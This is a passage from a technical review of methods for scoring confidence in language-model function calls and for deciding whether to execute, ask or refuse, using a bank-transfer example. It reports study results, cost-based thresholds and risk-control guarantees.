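This is positive when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*), which becomes the threshold. If a wrong transfer costs 9 credits, the threshold is 0.9. A call with a confidence of 0.95 has an expected gain of 0.5, and one with a confidence of 0.85 has an expected loss of 0.5. The researchers set *c* to 1/9, 1 and 9, which gives thresholds of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. They also average the utility over all thresholds between 0 and 1.

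The paper compares MICE with the raw probability of the call, excluding formatting tokens, and with two methods that recalibrate this probability on labelled calls. The table shows the average number of credits per request. The MICE result is for the version that uses a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, and the recalibration result is for the better of the two methods.

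| Model | Raw, cost 9 | Recalibrated, cost 9 | MICE, cost 9 | Recalibrated, all thresholds | MICE, all thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | −0.323 | 0.000 | 0.024 | 0.118 | 0.144 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.579 | 0.000 | 0.023 | 0.063 | 0.104 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −1.528 | 0.000 | 0.013 | 0.057 | 0.095 |

When wrong calls carried a high penalty, the raw probability was overconfident enough to cause losses. Recalibration prevented them by holding back every call. MICE let a few calls run and made a small gain, which was statistically significant for the first two models. That gain was still a tiny fraction of what was possible. The results at the lowest penalty imply that about 42% of Llama 3 8B's calls were correct, so a perfect classifier would have earned about 0.42 credits per request.

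MICE was significantly better than recalibration for all three models when the penalty for a wrong call was 1. The difference was not significant at a penalty of 1/9, where running almost every call is close to the best policy. MICE and the recalibrated scores had about the same calibration error, between 0.03 and 0.04, compared with 0.18 to 0.31 for the raw probability.

The probability of the call was still the most important input to MICE. In the random forest for Llama 3 8B, it was about three times as important as any single layer's similarity. With logistic regression, the probability alone did about as well as all the inputs together.

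The advantage also shrank on unfamiliar functions. When the researchers trained MICE on 49 APIs and tested it on the fiftieth, repeating this for every API, it did no better than recalibration trained on all 50. This is still useful for an application that often adds functions, but the gain from activations seems to depend on labelled calls to the same functions. Collecting them needn't take long, since MICE trained on 300 labelled calls beat the better recalibration method trained on all 1,500.

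### A simpler successor to MICE

*Harnessing the Latent Space* (Subramani, 2026) lists three limitations of MICE. The model that compares the drafts can take a great deal of compute to run, the tests covered only the Llama family, and the utility metric gives no credit for holding back a wrong call. *The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) addresses all three.

ACUTE trains a classifier directly on activations, without the drafts. One version averages a single layer's activations over the output tokens. Another compresses the activations of all layers into 20 numbers using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the activations vary most.

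The new metric, EURO, gives credit for running correct calls and for holding back wrong ones. The parameter *u*, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the relative importance of holding back wrong calls. A call should run when its confidence is above *u*.

```
        (1 − u) × correct calls run  +  u × wrong calls held back
EURO = ───────────────────────────────────────────────────────────
        (1 − u) × all correct calls  +  u × all wrong calls
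```

A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that always makes the wrong decision scores 0. A useless method can still score high. If half the calls are correct and *u* is 0.9, an application that never runs any calls scores 0.9, but it would score 0 on the older metric. A method that assigns every call a confidence of 0.5 scores an average of 0.75 across all values of *u*.

The table gives the results for function calls from APIGen, a public dataset, averaged over six models from four families.

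| Method | Calibration error | Average EURO |
|---|---|---|
| Raw probability of the call | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| Recalibrated probability | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| ACUTE, one late layer | 0.07 | 0.87 |
| ACUTE, 20 numbers from all layers | 0.06 | 0.88 |

ACUTE led to better decisions than recalibration, although its calibration error was higher. An uninformative method can score 0.75, so the increase from 0.78 to 0.88 is larger than it looks. The gain was only 0.01 or less for summaries of scientific papers.

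The raw probability scored only 0.28 here at low values of *u*, where an application should run most calls, so it must have been far too low for many correct calls. In the MICE experiments, it was too high for many wrong calls. A developer therefore can't assume that a model's raw probabilities are wrong in the same direction on every set of functions.

### Asking the model itself

Another option is to show the model its own call and ask whether the call is correct. This method, called P(true), uses the probability the model gives to the answer "true" as the confidence score. It requires one more short question to the model, but no training or labelled calls.

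Ye and colleagues found that P(true) was less reliable than G-NLL on every set of BFCL requests. On the four pooled tasks, its average AUROC was 0.68, against 0.76 for G-NLL. Its lowest AUROC was 0.62 on Parallel, where the model has to judge several calls with one answer. P(true) was also underconfident, meaning its probabilities were mostly lower than the share of correct calls.

The score's AUROC rose from 0.69 on Simple to 0.76 on Simple and Irrelevance combined, where the pool included calls that the model shouldn't have made. This was the same as semantic entropy with exact string matching. It may be easier for a model to detect that a body mass index function can't compute the area of a triangle than to detect one wrong value among several right ones.

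The eight models in this test are small, and larger models may judge their own calls better, as they did when checking their own answers in Ramachandran and Sarawagi's text-to-SQL tests. No comparable test on function calls appears to exist for the strongest current models. Even a larger model that wrongly takes "Maria" to mean Maria Keller when it writes a call may well do so again when it checks the call.

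### A second model that rates each field

A second model may not make the same mistakes as the first. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (Goh and Mueller, 2026) describes CONSTRUCT, in which a second model rates a structured output as a whole and field by field. The fields correspond to the arguments of a function call. Goh and Mueller work at Cleanlab, which developed the method for business customers.

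CONSTRUCT sends five questions to the second model at the same time. They are of three kinds:

- Some ask for one score for the whole output.
- Some ask for a score for every field.
- Some ask for a list of doubtful fields, followed by a score for the whole output. A field on the list gets 0.1 and every other field gets 0.9.

The score for each field is the average of its ratings. To score the whole output, the method first combines the ratings of individual fields using a harmonic mean, which is low if any one of them is low, and then averages the results.

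In an example by Goh and Mueller, a model extracts data from a payment notice dated February 12, 2024, for $1,530.00, but writes the date as `2024-02-31` and the amount as `1530.50`. CONSTRUCT gives these fields scores of 0.03 and 0.16, and gives the vendor and currency 0.99 and 0.98. The average of the four scores is 0.54, but their harmonic mean is 0.10. The harmonic mean is safer than the average but can still be too high. If nine arguments are certain and a tenth has a 10% chance of being right, the harmonic mean is 0.53, although the whole call has only a 10% chance of being right.

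Goh and Mueller tested CONSTRUCT on four sets of documents, including financial news and insurance claims. GPT-4.1-mini rated the outputs of five models, including the stronger GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. CONSTRUCT had a higher AUROC than the alternatives on every set, for whole outputs and for single fields. Among these alternatives, asking the second model about each field separately worked better than asking it to rate all fields at once, but the number of questions grows with the number of fields. One company ran into usage limits when it tried this with more than 50 fields.

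As on ParamBench, individual fields were right far more often than whole outputs. In documents with personal information, GPT-5 got 97.9% of fields right but only 46% of documents completely right.

The results may not carry over to function calls. In most of these tests the right value is written in the document, so the second model can check the answer against it. But a request such as "Send Maria 250 euros" doesn't specify which Maria the customer means. The second model might detect the ambiguity if given the contact list, but it can't resolve it. The comparison with token probabilities is also incomplete. Goh and Mueller used the average log-probability, which corresponds to AVG, and didn't test the sum. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro provided no token probabilities.

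### When the model misreads its input

Suppose a customer sends the bank's assistant a blurred photo of an invoice for 250 euros, and the model misreads the amount as 260. It can then write `amount=260` with a probability close to 1, because that matches what it read. The token probability reflects uncertainty about what to write given the model's reading of the photo, so it may not reveal that the reading is wrong.

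In *Beyond Logprobs*, Kumar (2026) studied this problem with GPT-4o, which extracted fields from scanned invoices. Kumar works at Perfios, the software company that developed the system. About 27% of the extracted fields were wrong. The table shows how well different scores detected errors among 267 test fields.

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Confidence that the model states as a number | 0.692 |
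| Average token log-probability | 0.705 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.744 |
| Classifier trained on token probabilities and entropies | 0.880 |
| Classifier trained on text-recognition signals | 0.896 |
| Classifier trained on all signals | 0.928 |

The text-recognition signals are confidence scores for each word, produced by a separate program that reads the scan. Kumar concludes that the extraction errors come from the documents rather than the model, so scan quality is a better guide than token probabilities. The table supports a weaker claim, because a classifier trained on token probabilities was only 0.016 behind the one trained on text recognition, a small difference when about 71 fields were wrong. Most of the improvement over the simple average came from training a classifier on labelled fields. The two signals do complement each other, since combining them with the rest gave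 the best result.

Kumar's system also has the model read each document in two ways. One prompt requests a specific field, which makes the model more likely to invent a value when the field is missing. The other requests any relevant values in the document, so the model may overlook a field but is less likely to invent one. Adding the second reading raised the AUROC from 0.911 to 0.928. When the system accepted the 80% of fields with the highest confidence, 99.1% were right, or about two errors in 214 fields. Without retraining, it had an AUROC of 0.858 on a set of shop receipts.

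The same risk exists whenever an argument comes from a scan, a search result or the output of an earlier call. If an earlier call returned the wrong account number, the model may copy it with complete confidence. A probe might not help, since the model has processed the number correctly. The application would need to check the source of the value as well as the call.

### What each method needs

The methods make different demands on a developer. The table lists what the studies used.

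| Method | Labelled examples | Access to the first model | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, Yeats and colleagues | 525 calls | weights | a small classifier, and sometimes another pass over the finished call |
| Tool vectors | a few requests per tool | weights | under 0.1 milliseconds |
| MICE | 1,500 calls, though 300 did well | weights | a draft from every layer and a model to compare them |
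| P(true) | none | token probabilities | one short question |
| CONSTRUCT | none | its input and output only | five calls to a second model |
| Kumar's system | 1,072 fields | token probabilities | two readings and a text-recognition program |

Probes take little compute to run, but each is tied to one model. A new model has different activations, so the developer has to collect and label its calls, then train the probe again. Common software for running models can also leave out activations the probe needs. The program that Yeats and colleagues used to generate calls returned only the last layer's activations, so they passed each finished call through a second program to get the others. A developer can't build a probe for a closed model.

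P(true) and CONSTRUCT can score a call on the first day, but setting a sensible threshold still requires some labelled calls. CONSTRUCT also sends the customer's data to another model, which a bank may not be allowed to do if another company runs that model.

The AUROCs in these studies aren't comparable enough to show which method is best. Yeats and colleagues' probes mostly scored above 0.80, and G-NLL scored 0.76 in Ye and colleagues' benchmark, but the first study includes Java requests and unparseable output, while the second leaves out both. The two studies also used different models. Kumar's 0.928 is for individual invoice fields, many of which may be easy to judge.

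Comparisons on the same outputs are more informative. In these, MICE and ACUTE both led to better decisions than recalibrated token probabilities. Like Yu and colleagues' results for single arguments, this favours using activations when a developer has labelled calls to the functions in use. But MICE lost its advantage on unfamiliar functions, so a developer who expects new functions should leave some functions out of the training data and compare the probe with G-NLL on those.

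## Deciding whether to execute, ask or refuse

An application still needs a rule for acting on the score. The bank's assistant can run a transfer, ask the customer about it or decline it. The best choice depends on the probability that the call is correct and on how bad each outcome would be.

### A threshold from costs

Suppose a correct transfer is worth *B*, a wrong one loses *L*, and asking the customer costs *a*, all in the same unit. If the call is correct with probability *p*, the expected values are:

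```
execute:  pB − (1 − p)L
ask:      −a
```

Executing is better when *pB* − (1 − *p*)*L* is greater than −*a*. Collecting the terms in *p* gives the threshold:

```
p > (L − a) / (B + L)
```

With *B* = 1, *L* = 20 and *a* = 1, the threshold is 19/21, or about 0.90. A transfer that is 95% likely to be right should run, and one that is 85% likely should not.

This formula assumes that asking brings no benefit. If the customer answers and the right transfer goes through, asking is worth *B* − *a* instead of −*a*, and the threshold rises to 1 − *a*/(*B* + *L*), or 0.95 here. If the alternative to executing is refusing, which is worth 0, the threshold is *L*/(*B* + *L*). MICE's utility metric is based on this rule.

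The table keeps *B* and *a* at 1 and varies the loss.

| Loss from a wrong call | Threshold if asking only costs something | Threshold if the answer leads to the right call |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.998 | 0.999 |

In the first row, which roughly describes a hotel search, a mistake is no worse than a question, so by the first formula the application should never ask. In the last row, the call has to be right 998 times in 1,000, and a developer would need thousands of labelled calls to check that a score can identify calls that reliable. For very large transfers, asking for confirmation every time is simpler.

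### Turning a score into a probability

The formula needs calibrated probabilities, and those from G-NLL were mostly too low on BFCL. A developer can correct them with labelled calls that were not used to choose the score or test the result.

Suppose Platt scaling on such calls gives this curve:

```
probability correct = sigmoid(3 − 2 × G-NLL)
```

A probability of 19/21 means odds of 9.5 to 1, and the logarithm of 9.5 is 2.25. The curve reaches that value when G-NLL is (3 − 2.25)/2, or about 0.37, so the application should run calls that score below 0.37. Without the correction, a raw probability of 19/21 corresponds to a G-NLL of 0.10. The application would hold back every call between 0.10 and 0.37, even though their corrected probabilities are high enough.

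Platt scaling changes the threshold but not the order of the calls, so a bank that executes the 70% of calls ranked safest executes the same calls with or without it.

Some other corrections can change the ranking. Ye and colleagues point out that isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function, creates ties by giving all the calls on one step the same probability. Histogram binning replaces each score with the accuracy of its bin, so it can reverse the order of two calls if the bin with higher scores is less accurate. Rescaling the model's outputs at each token before adding up the losses can also reorder calls of different lengths.

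P(true), the score from asking the model whether its own call is correct, can't be corrected with a rising curve because accuracy doesn't increase steadily with the score. About 75% of calls with a P(true) near 0.2 were correct, compared with 63% near 0.5 and nearly 90% near 0.8, and accuracy declined again at higher scores. For G-NLL and MAX, the relationship between score and accuracy was close to monotone, so both should be easy to correct.

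### What holding back calls achieves

A risk-coverage curve shows coverage and risk at every possible threshold. Coverage is the share of calls the application executes, starting with the least uncertain, and risk is the share of executed calls that are wrong. With a useful score, risk falls as coverage falls.

Ye and colleagues report these curves for G-NLL restricted to decision-carrying tokens, averaged over their eight models. They plot accuracy (one minus the risk).

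| Requests | Accuracy, all calls | Without the most uncertain 30% | Only the least uncertain 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | just under 92% | 96% | about 98% |
| Multiple | 90% | 95% | about 98% |
| Parallel | 84% | 90% | 95% |
| Parallel-Multiple | 79% | 86% | 93% |

With the unwanted calls from Irrelevance included, holding back 30% of the calls raised accuracy from about 75% to 85% on one set and from about 80% to 90% on the other.

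Parallel-Multiple has 200 requests, about 42 of which get a wrong response. The threshold holds back 60 responses, of which about 22 are wrong and 38 are correct. About 20 of the remaining 140 are wrong. A perfect score would have stopped every error by holding back 21% of the responses.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on the losses involved. The table applies the earlier values (a benefit of 1, a loss of 20 and a penalty of 1 for asking) to the approximate numbers of right and wrong responses.

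| Policy | Simple, 400 requests | Parallel-Multiple, 200 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Execute everything | −293 | −682 |
| Ask about the most uncertain 30% | −71 | −340 |
| Ask about everything | −400 | −200 |

All the totals are negative because one wrong call cancels out twenty correct ones. On Simple, asking about the most uncertain 30% is clearly the best of the three options. On Parallel-Multiple, asking every time is better, since 14% of the executed responses would still be wrong. Executing only the least uncertain 10% and asking about the rest would be slightly better than that, at about −189. So a rejection rate that works well for one kind of request can be a poor choice for another.

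### Why the best score depends on how much is held back

An application that rejects 30% of its calls needs the errors to be among that 30%. How the score orders the other 70% makes no difference to the application, but it affects the AUROC. The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) covers only rejections up to a chosen limit. It compares the error rate among the remaining calls under three rejection orders: by the score, at random, and by an oracle that rejects wrong calls first. Each *A* below is the area under the error-rate curve as rejection rises from zero to that limit.

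```
PRR = (A_random − A_score) / (A_random − A_oracle)
```

A PRR of 1 matches the oracle, 0 matches random rejection, and 0.5 means the score achieves half of the possible reduction in errors.

For example, suppose that two of ten calls are wrong and the application may reject up to three. Two scores rank the calls from most to least uncertain:

| | Positions of the wrong calls | AUROC | PRR at 30% |
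|---|---|---|---|
| Score A | 3rd and 4th | 0.75 | −0.11 |
| Score B | 1st and 8th | 0.63 | 0.49 |

Score A has the higher AUROC because it ranks both errors fairly high. But the two calls it ranks highest are correct, so rejecting them raises the error rate among the remaining calls. Score B ranks one error first and the other near the bottom.

Ye and colleagues found the same difference, but smaller, on their four pooled tasks. The last column of the table is the area under the risk-coverage curve, rescaled so that 0 is perfect and 1 is random.

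| Score | AUROC | PRR at 30% | PRR at 50% | Rescaled area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-NLL, all tokens | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| G-NLL, decision-carrying tokens | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| Entropy, exact strings | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Entropy, AST groups | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.52 |

At 30% rejection, entropy with AST groups beat plain G-NLL on all eight sets of answerable requests, despite its lower AUROC. This is probably because many of the calls with the highest entropy are errors. Ten sampled calls that still differ after AST matching are strong evidence of real uncertainty, whereas plain G-NLL can rank a call near the top because the model was unsure about quotation marks. Entropy does worse among the calls that look safe because of its ties at zero, which probably explains its lower AUROC.

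Restricting G-NLL to decision-carrying tokens removes much of the harmless uncertainty from the top of its ranking, which closes most of the gap at 30% rejection. At that limit, the restricted score had the best PRR on seven of the ten sets, while the entropy kept a small lead on Multiple and two of the pools. At 50%, the restricted score had the best PRR on all ten.

The differences are small. On the four pooled tasks, the typical standard error for one model's PRR is about 0.05, and Ye and colleagues didn't test whether the differences are statistically significant. The much larger difference in the last column matters for an application that executes only its safest calls because errors would be serious.

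### Guarantees and the labels behind them

A bank may want a limit on its errors instead of an estimate. Conformal risk control uses labelled examples to set a threshold on the score that keeps the average error on new requests below a chosen level, provided the new requests come from the same source as the examples. This limit holds even if the score is poor, but a poor score leads to more abstentions.

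This guarantee is easy to misread because its usual version for abstention limits errors as a share of all requests. A withheld output counts as no error. With a 10% limit and 1,000 requests, up to 100 wrong calls may run on average. If the application executes only 300 calls, a third of them could be wrong and the limit would still hold.

A stricter rule limits the error rate among the executed calls. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, derive one from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average can be from its true value. The developer fixes *K* candidate thresholds in advance. A threshold qualifies if

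```
observed error rate + √( ln(K/δ) / (2n) ) ≤ ε
```

where *n* is the number of labelled calls that it would execute and ε is the highest acceptable error rate. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error rate is below ε for every threshold that qualifies.

With 20 candidates, δ = 0.1 and 1,000 executed calls, the second term is 0.051, so the developer couldn't guarantee an error rate of at most 5% even if all 1,000 calls were correct. Reducing the term to 0.01 takes about 26,500 calls. Hoeffding's inequality gives a very loose bound when errors are rare. With an exact calculation for right-or-wrong labels, 104 calls without an error would be enough to guarantee 5%. Calls from the same task depend on one another, so the developer should use only one from each task.

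Both kinds of guarantee concern outputs that are labelled wrong. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, measured the practical effect of this in text-to-SQL. Their system samples 50 queries for each question and groups those that return the same result. It answers with a query from the largest group and uses that group's share of the samples as its confidence. Conformal risk control then sets a confidence threshold for a nominal risk of 10%.

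The usual labels come from running the model's query and a reference query on one database. Two queries that mean different things can return the same table if the data doesn't distinguish them. The researchers therefore also compared the queries on several databases designed to expose such differences. Across four models and 508 questions, the risk under these stricter labels was 2.7 to 10.2 percentage points higher than under the usual ones.

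Two SQL experts then judged the answers of two models without seeing either set of labels. The thresholds set for a 10% risk had actual risks of 20.0% and 17.2% according to the experts' verdicts. The guarantee was mathematically sound, but many wrong answers had been labeled correct.

The stricter labels weren't reliable either. The experts found errors in only about 36% of the answers marked wrong, and in 15% to 18% of those marked correct. One cause is that an estimated 17.5% of the benchmark's questions have a defective reference query.

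The labels also affected which confidence score looked best. In all 16 comparisons, scores based on grouping the results looked better when the database that defined the groups also supplied the labels. Building a score on the larger set of databases appeared to raise its AUROC by about nine points with the stricter labels, but with the experts' labels the gain was 7.0 points for one model and 1.5 for the other.

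The direction of the error may differ for function calls. BFCL's known faults mostly mark correct calls as wrong, which would make a guarantee too cautious instead of too lenient. A reference that wrongly names Maria Keller would have the opposite effect, because it would lead the application to accept transfers to the wrong person. Having people check a sample of accepted and rejected calls would show which problem is larger.

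### Asking about a missing or ambiguous argument

Abstaining is most useful when it leads to a question that the customer can answer. Suppose the model is 60% sure that "Maria" is Maria Keller and, independently, 95% sure that the amount is 250 euros. The probability that the call is right is 0.57. Using the earlier values, the expected value of executing it is 0.57 − 0.43 × 20, or about −8.0.

If the assistant asks "Which Maria?", the probability that the call is right rises to 0.95. Executing it is then worth −0.05, or −1.05 after subtracting 1 for asking the question. Asking about the amount first would leave the probability at 0.60 and the total at −8.4, so the assistant should clearly ask about Maria first. A second question, about the amount, would add only slightly more value than the 1 subtracted for asking it.

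This comparison is called the value of information, and it requires a separate probability for each argument. According to Zhang and colleagues, SAGE-Agent (Suri and colleagues, 2025) selects its questions by value of information and separates doubt about what the user wants from doubt about the model.

That separation matters because, as Lin and colleagues point out, an ambiguous request is a reason to ask the user, while a gap in the model's knowledge is a reason to look something up or pass the task to someone else. A single uncertainty score can't distinguish between the two, and it may be low even when the request is ambiguous. Given "Send Maria some money", a model might fill in 50 euros with high probability because 50 is a common amount, and every sample might give that amount.

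Zhou and colleagues tested SAGE-Agent with Qwen3-4B-Thinking. One of the benchmarks, When2Call, tests whether a model correctly chooses between making a call, asking and declining. The table also includes the version of the model they trained with their uncertainty-aware reward. All figures are percentages.

| | When2Call accuracy | Hallucinated calls | BFCL v4 overall | BFCL v4 multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
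| Original model | 69.4 | 41.5 | 38.6 | 52.0 |
| With SAGE-Agent | 73.4 | 0.0 | 41.2 | 41.5 |
| After Zhou and colleagues' training | 80.8 | 17.8 | 48.0 | 49.6 |

SAGE-Agent eliminated hallucinated calls on When2Call without training, but the multi-turn score fell by 10.5 points. With the larger Qwen3-8B-Thinking model, When2Call accuracy rose from 45.2% to 71.9% and the multi-turn score fell by only 1.4 points. The results don't explain the drop, but questions may help less in a test where the user's messages are written in advance.

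A model can also learn to ask better questions. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) trains a small model with a reward that depends on how much the user's answer raises the probability of the user's true goal. If the answer about Maria raises that probability from 0.57 to 0.95, the gain in log-probability is 0.51. If the probability was already 0.95 and the answer doesn't change it, the gain is zero. A reward based only on the final probability would rate both questions equally, although the second wasted the user's time.

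### Weighing the consequence of each call

The harm from a wrong call varies much more than the burden of asking a question. Zhang and colleagues' CASEL system therefore multiplies the calibrated probability that a call is wrong by an estimate of the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate starts with a fixed severity for each function, based on, for example, whether it can change data or transfer money. It also accounts for the size of the action, such as the amount of money or the number of records.

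CASEL then chooses how to handle the call. It can execute it, have another program verify it, try it in a sandbox (a copy of the system where mistakes do no harm) or ask a person to approve it. Each option leaves some fraction of the risk and has a cost:

```
total = remaining fraction × probability wrong × harm + cost of the option
```

The next table applies the paper's assumed values to three calls, each with a 20% chance of being wrong. It leaves out the small added penalty for interrupting a person.

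| Call | Harm | Execute | Verify | Sandbox | Approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for hotels | 0.05 | **0.010** | 0.024 | – | – |
| Edit a saved contact | 0.40 | 0.080 | 0.054 | **0.044** | – |
| Transfer money | 0.90 | 0.180 | 0.096 | – | **0.051** |

A threshold on uncertainty alone would treat all three calls the same. The dashes mark options that CASEL rules out. For example, a sandbox isn't available for an irreversible action, and approval is reserved for serious ones.

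Zhang and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation of tasks with 20 calls each. All the methods in the table had the same options and used the same amount of computation.

| Calls ranked by | Tasks with a serious error | Calls sent to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 14.8% | 6.9% |
| Harm | 4.4% | 13.8% |
| Uncertainty × harm | 5.8% | 12.6% |
| CASEL's full formula | 7.0% | 8.7% |

Taking harm into account made a large difference. CASEL's formula did no better at preventing serious errors than ranking calls by the product, but it sent about 30% fewer calls to a person. Matching the response to whether an action is reversible also mattered a great deal. When CASEL could only verify calls, the share of tasks with a serious error rose to 15.5%.

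The simulation didn't use a language model. The researchers generated the error probabilities and harms at random and assumed, for instance, that human approval removes 96% of the risk. When they halved the effectiveness of every option, serious errors under CASEL tripled to 21%, though CASEL still did better than ranking by uncertainty. The comparison is a good argument for including harm in the rule, but it can't be used to predict how many errors a real application would avoid.

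The simulation also covered ambiguous requests, which made up 10% of the calls in one test. Verification can't resolve these. Giving CASEL a separate ambiguity signal, so that it could ask the user, reduced the share of tasks with a serious error from 18.5% to 8.4%. This result again depends on an assumption, that asking the user resolves 95% of the ambiguity.

### Calls inside longer tasks

Small risks add up when a task needs many calls. If each call has a 2% chance of failing once the earlier ones have succeeded, a 20-call task succeeds 67% of the time and a 50-call task succeeds 36% of the time.

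It is tempting to estimate a task's chance of success by multiplying the confidence scores of its calls. Lin and colleagues show that this can be wrong even if every score is perfectly calibrated. Suppose the assistant looks up Maria's account number and then sends the money, and both calls depend on the same guess between Keller and Santos. Each call is right with probability 0.6. Multiplying gives 0.36, but the calls are right or wrong together, so the task succeeds with probability 0.6. For two calls with success probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂ and a correlation of ρ, the exact formula is:

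```
P(both correct) = p₁p₂ + ρ √( p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) )
```

In their experiments with ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, the product was too low for both models beyond the first few steps. The formula also assumes that one failure ruins the task, which isn't true of an agent that notices a failed call and tries again.

In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, setting a limit on each task's total risk and intervening once the task reached it raised the share of tasks with a serious error from 7.0% to 11.8%, with the same amount of computation. After a task reached the limit, CASEL intervened on low-risk calls late in the task.

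Even a correct call can return a wrong result. Lymperopoulos and Sarathy (2025), in *Tools in the Loop*, studied systems in which a model calls a classifier and then answers a question using its output. Their simplest score adds two entropies:

```
total uncertainty = entropy of the answer, given the tool's output
                  + entropy of the tool's output
```

They tested it on 120 questions about iris flowers and 120 about diabetes. The table shows the AUROCs for two of the three models.

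| | Answer only | Tool only | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, flowers | 0.615 | 0.806 | 0.845 |
| Llama 3 8B, diabetes | 0.663 | 0.642 | 0.791 |
| Mistral 7B, flowers | 0.667 | 0.753 | 0.786 |
| Mistral 7B, diabetes | 0.516 | 0.781 | 0.782 |

The sum was always at least as good as either part. But the classifier was simulated, and it guessed at random half the time and reported its own uncertainty accurately. Many real tools, such as a currency converter, return a value with no measure of uncertainty. The score also leaves out uncertainty about the call itself and assumes that the answer follows almost directly from the tool's output. Lymperopoulos and Sarathy expect the score to become less accurate when a task needs several rounds of calls.

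A tool's output can also change a model's stated confidence. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, compared Qwen2.5-3B with and without tools on questions it got wrong in every setting. On Natural Questions, its average confidence in its wrong answers was 0.88 without tools and 0.95 after training to use web search. On competition mathematics problems, it fell from 0.97 to 0.87 after training to use a code interpreter. A search nearly always returns something that looks relevant, while a program that fails gives an error message. The comparison covers only one small model, but it suggests that a threshold for stated confidence may need to depend on which tools the model has used.

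Confidence early in a long search is a poor predictor of whether the final answer will be right. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, tested five open models on research questions that often took 20 to 30 steps. They asked the models for a confidence score at every step and also computed several scores from token probabilities. Halfway through, no score had an average AUROC above 0.60 for predicting whether the final answer would be right. Even 90% of the way through, none reached 0.70. At the last step, the stated confidence reached 0.85.

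The main reason seems to be that the models often abandoned one line of search for another. On one benchmark, 87% of the runs contained at least one such change, with an average of 8.5 per run. Confidence in a line of search that the model later abandons has little to do with the final answer. Confidence became much more informative after the last change.

Coding tasks were a partial exception. Halfway through, the stated confidence of three models had AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.78. Commands in a coding task create and change files, so an early mistake limits what the model can do later, and changes of direction were less common.

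Li and colleagues also compared two ways of using confidence in research tasks. One interrupted the model and asked it to reflect whenever its confidence dropped. The other let the model finish and, if its final confidence was low, restarted the task with a note that the previous answer was probably wrong. With a similar number of steps, restarting gave more accurate answers for both models tested.

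Restarting works for research because searching and reading web pages leave nothing to undo. If a task includes a bank transfer, the money will already be gone by the time the final confidence is available. An assistant can therefore wait until the end to check its searches, but it has to check a transfer just before making it, using a score for that particular call.
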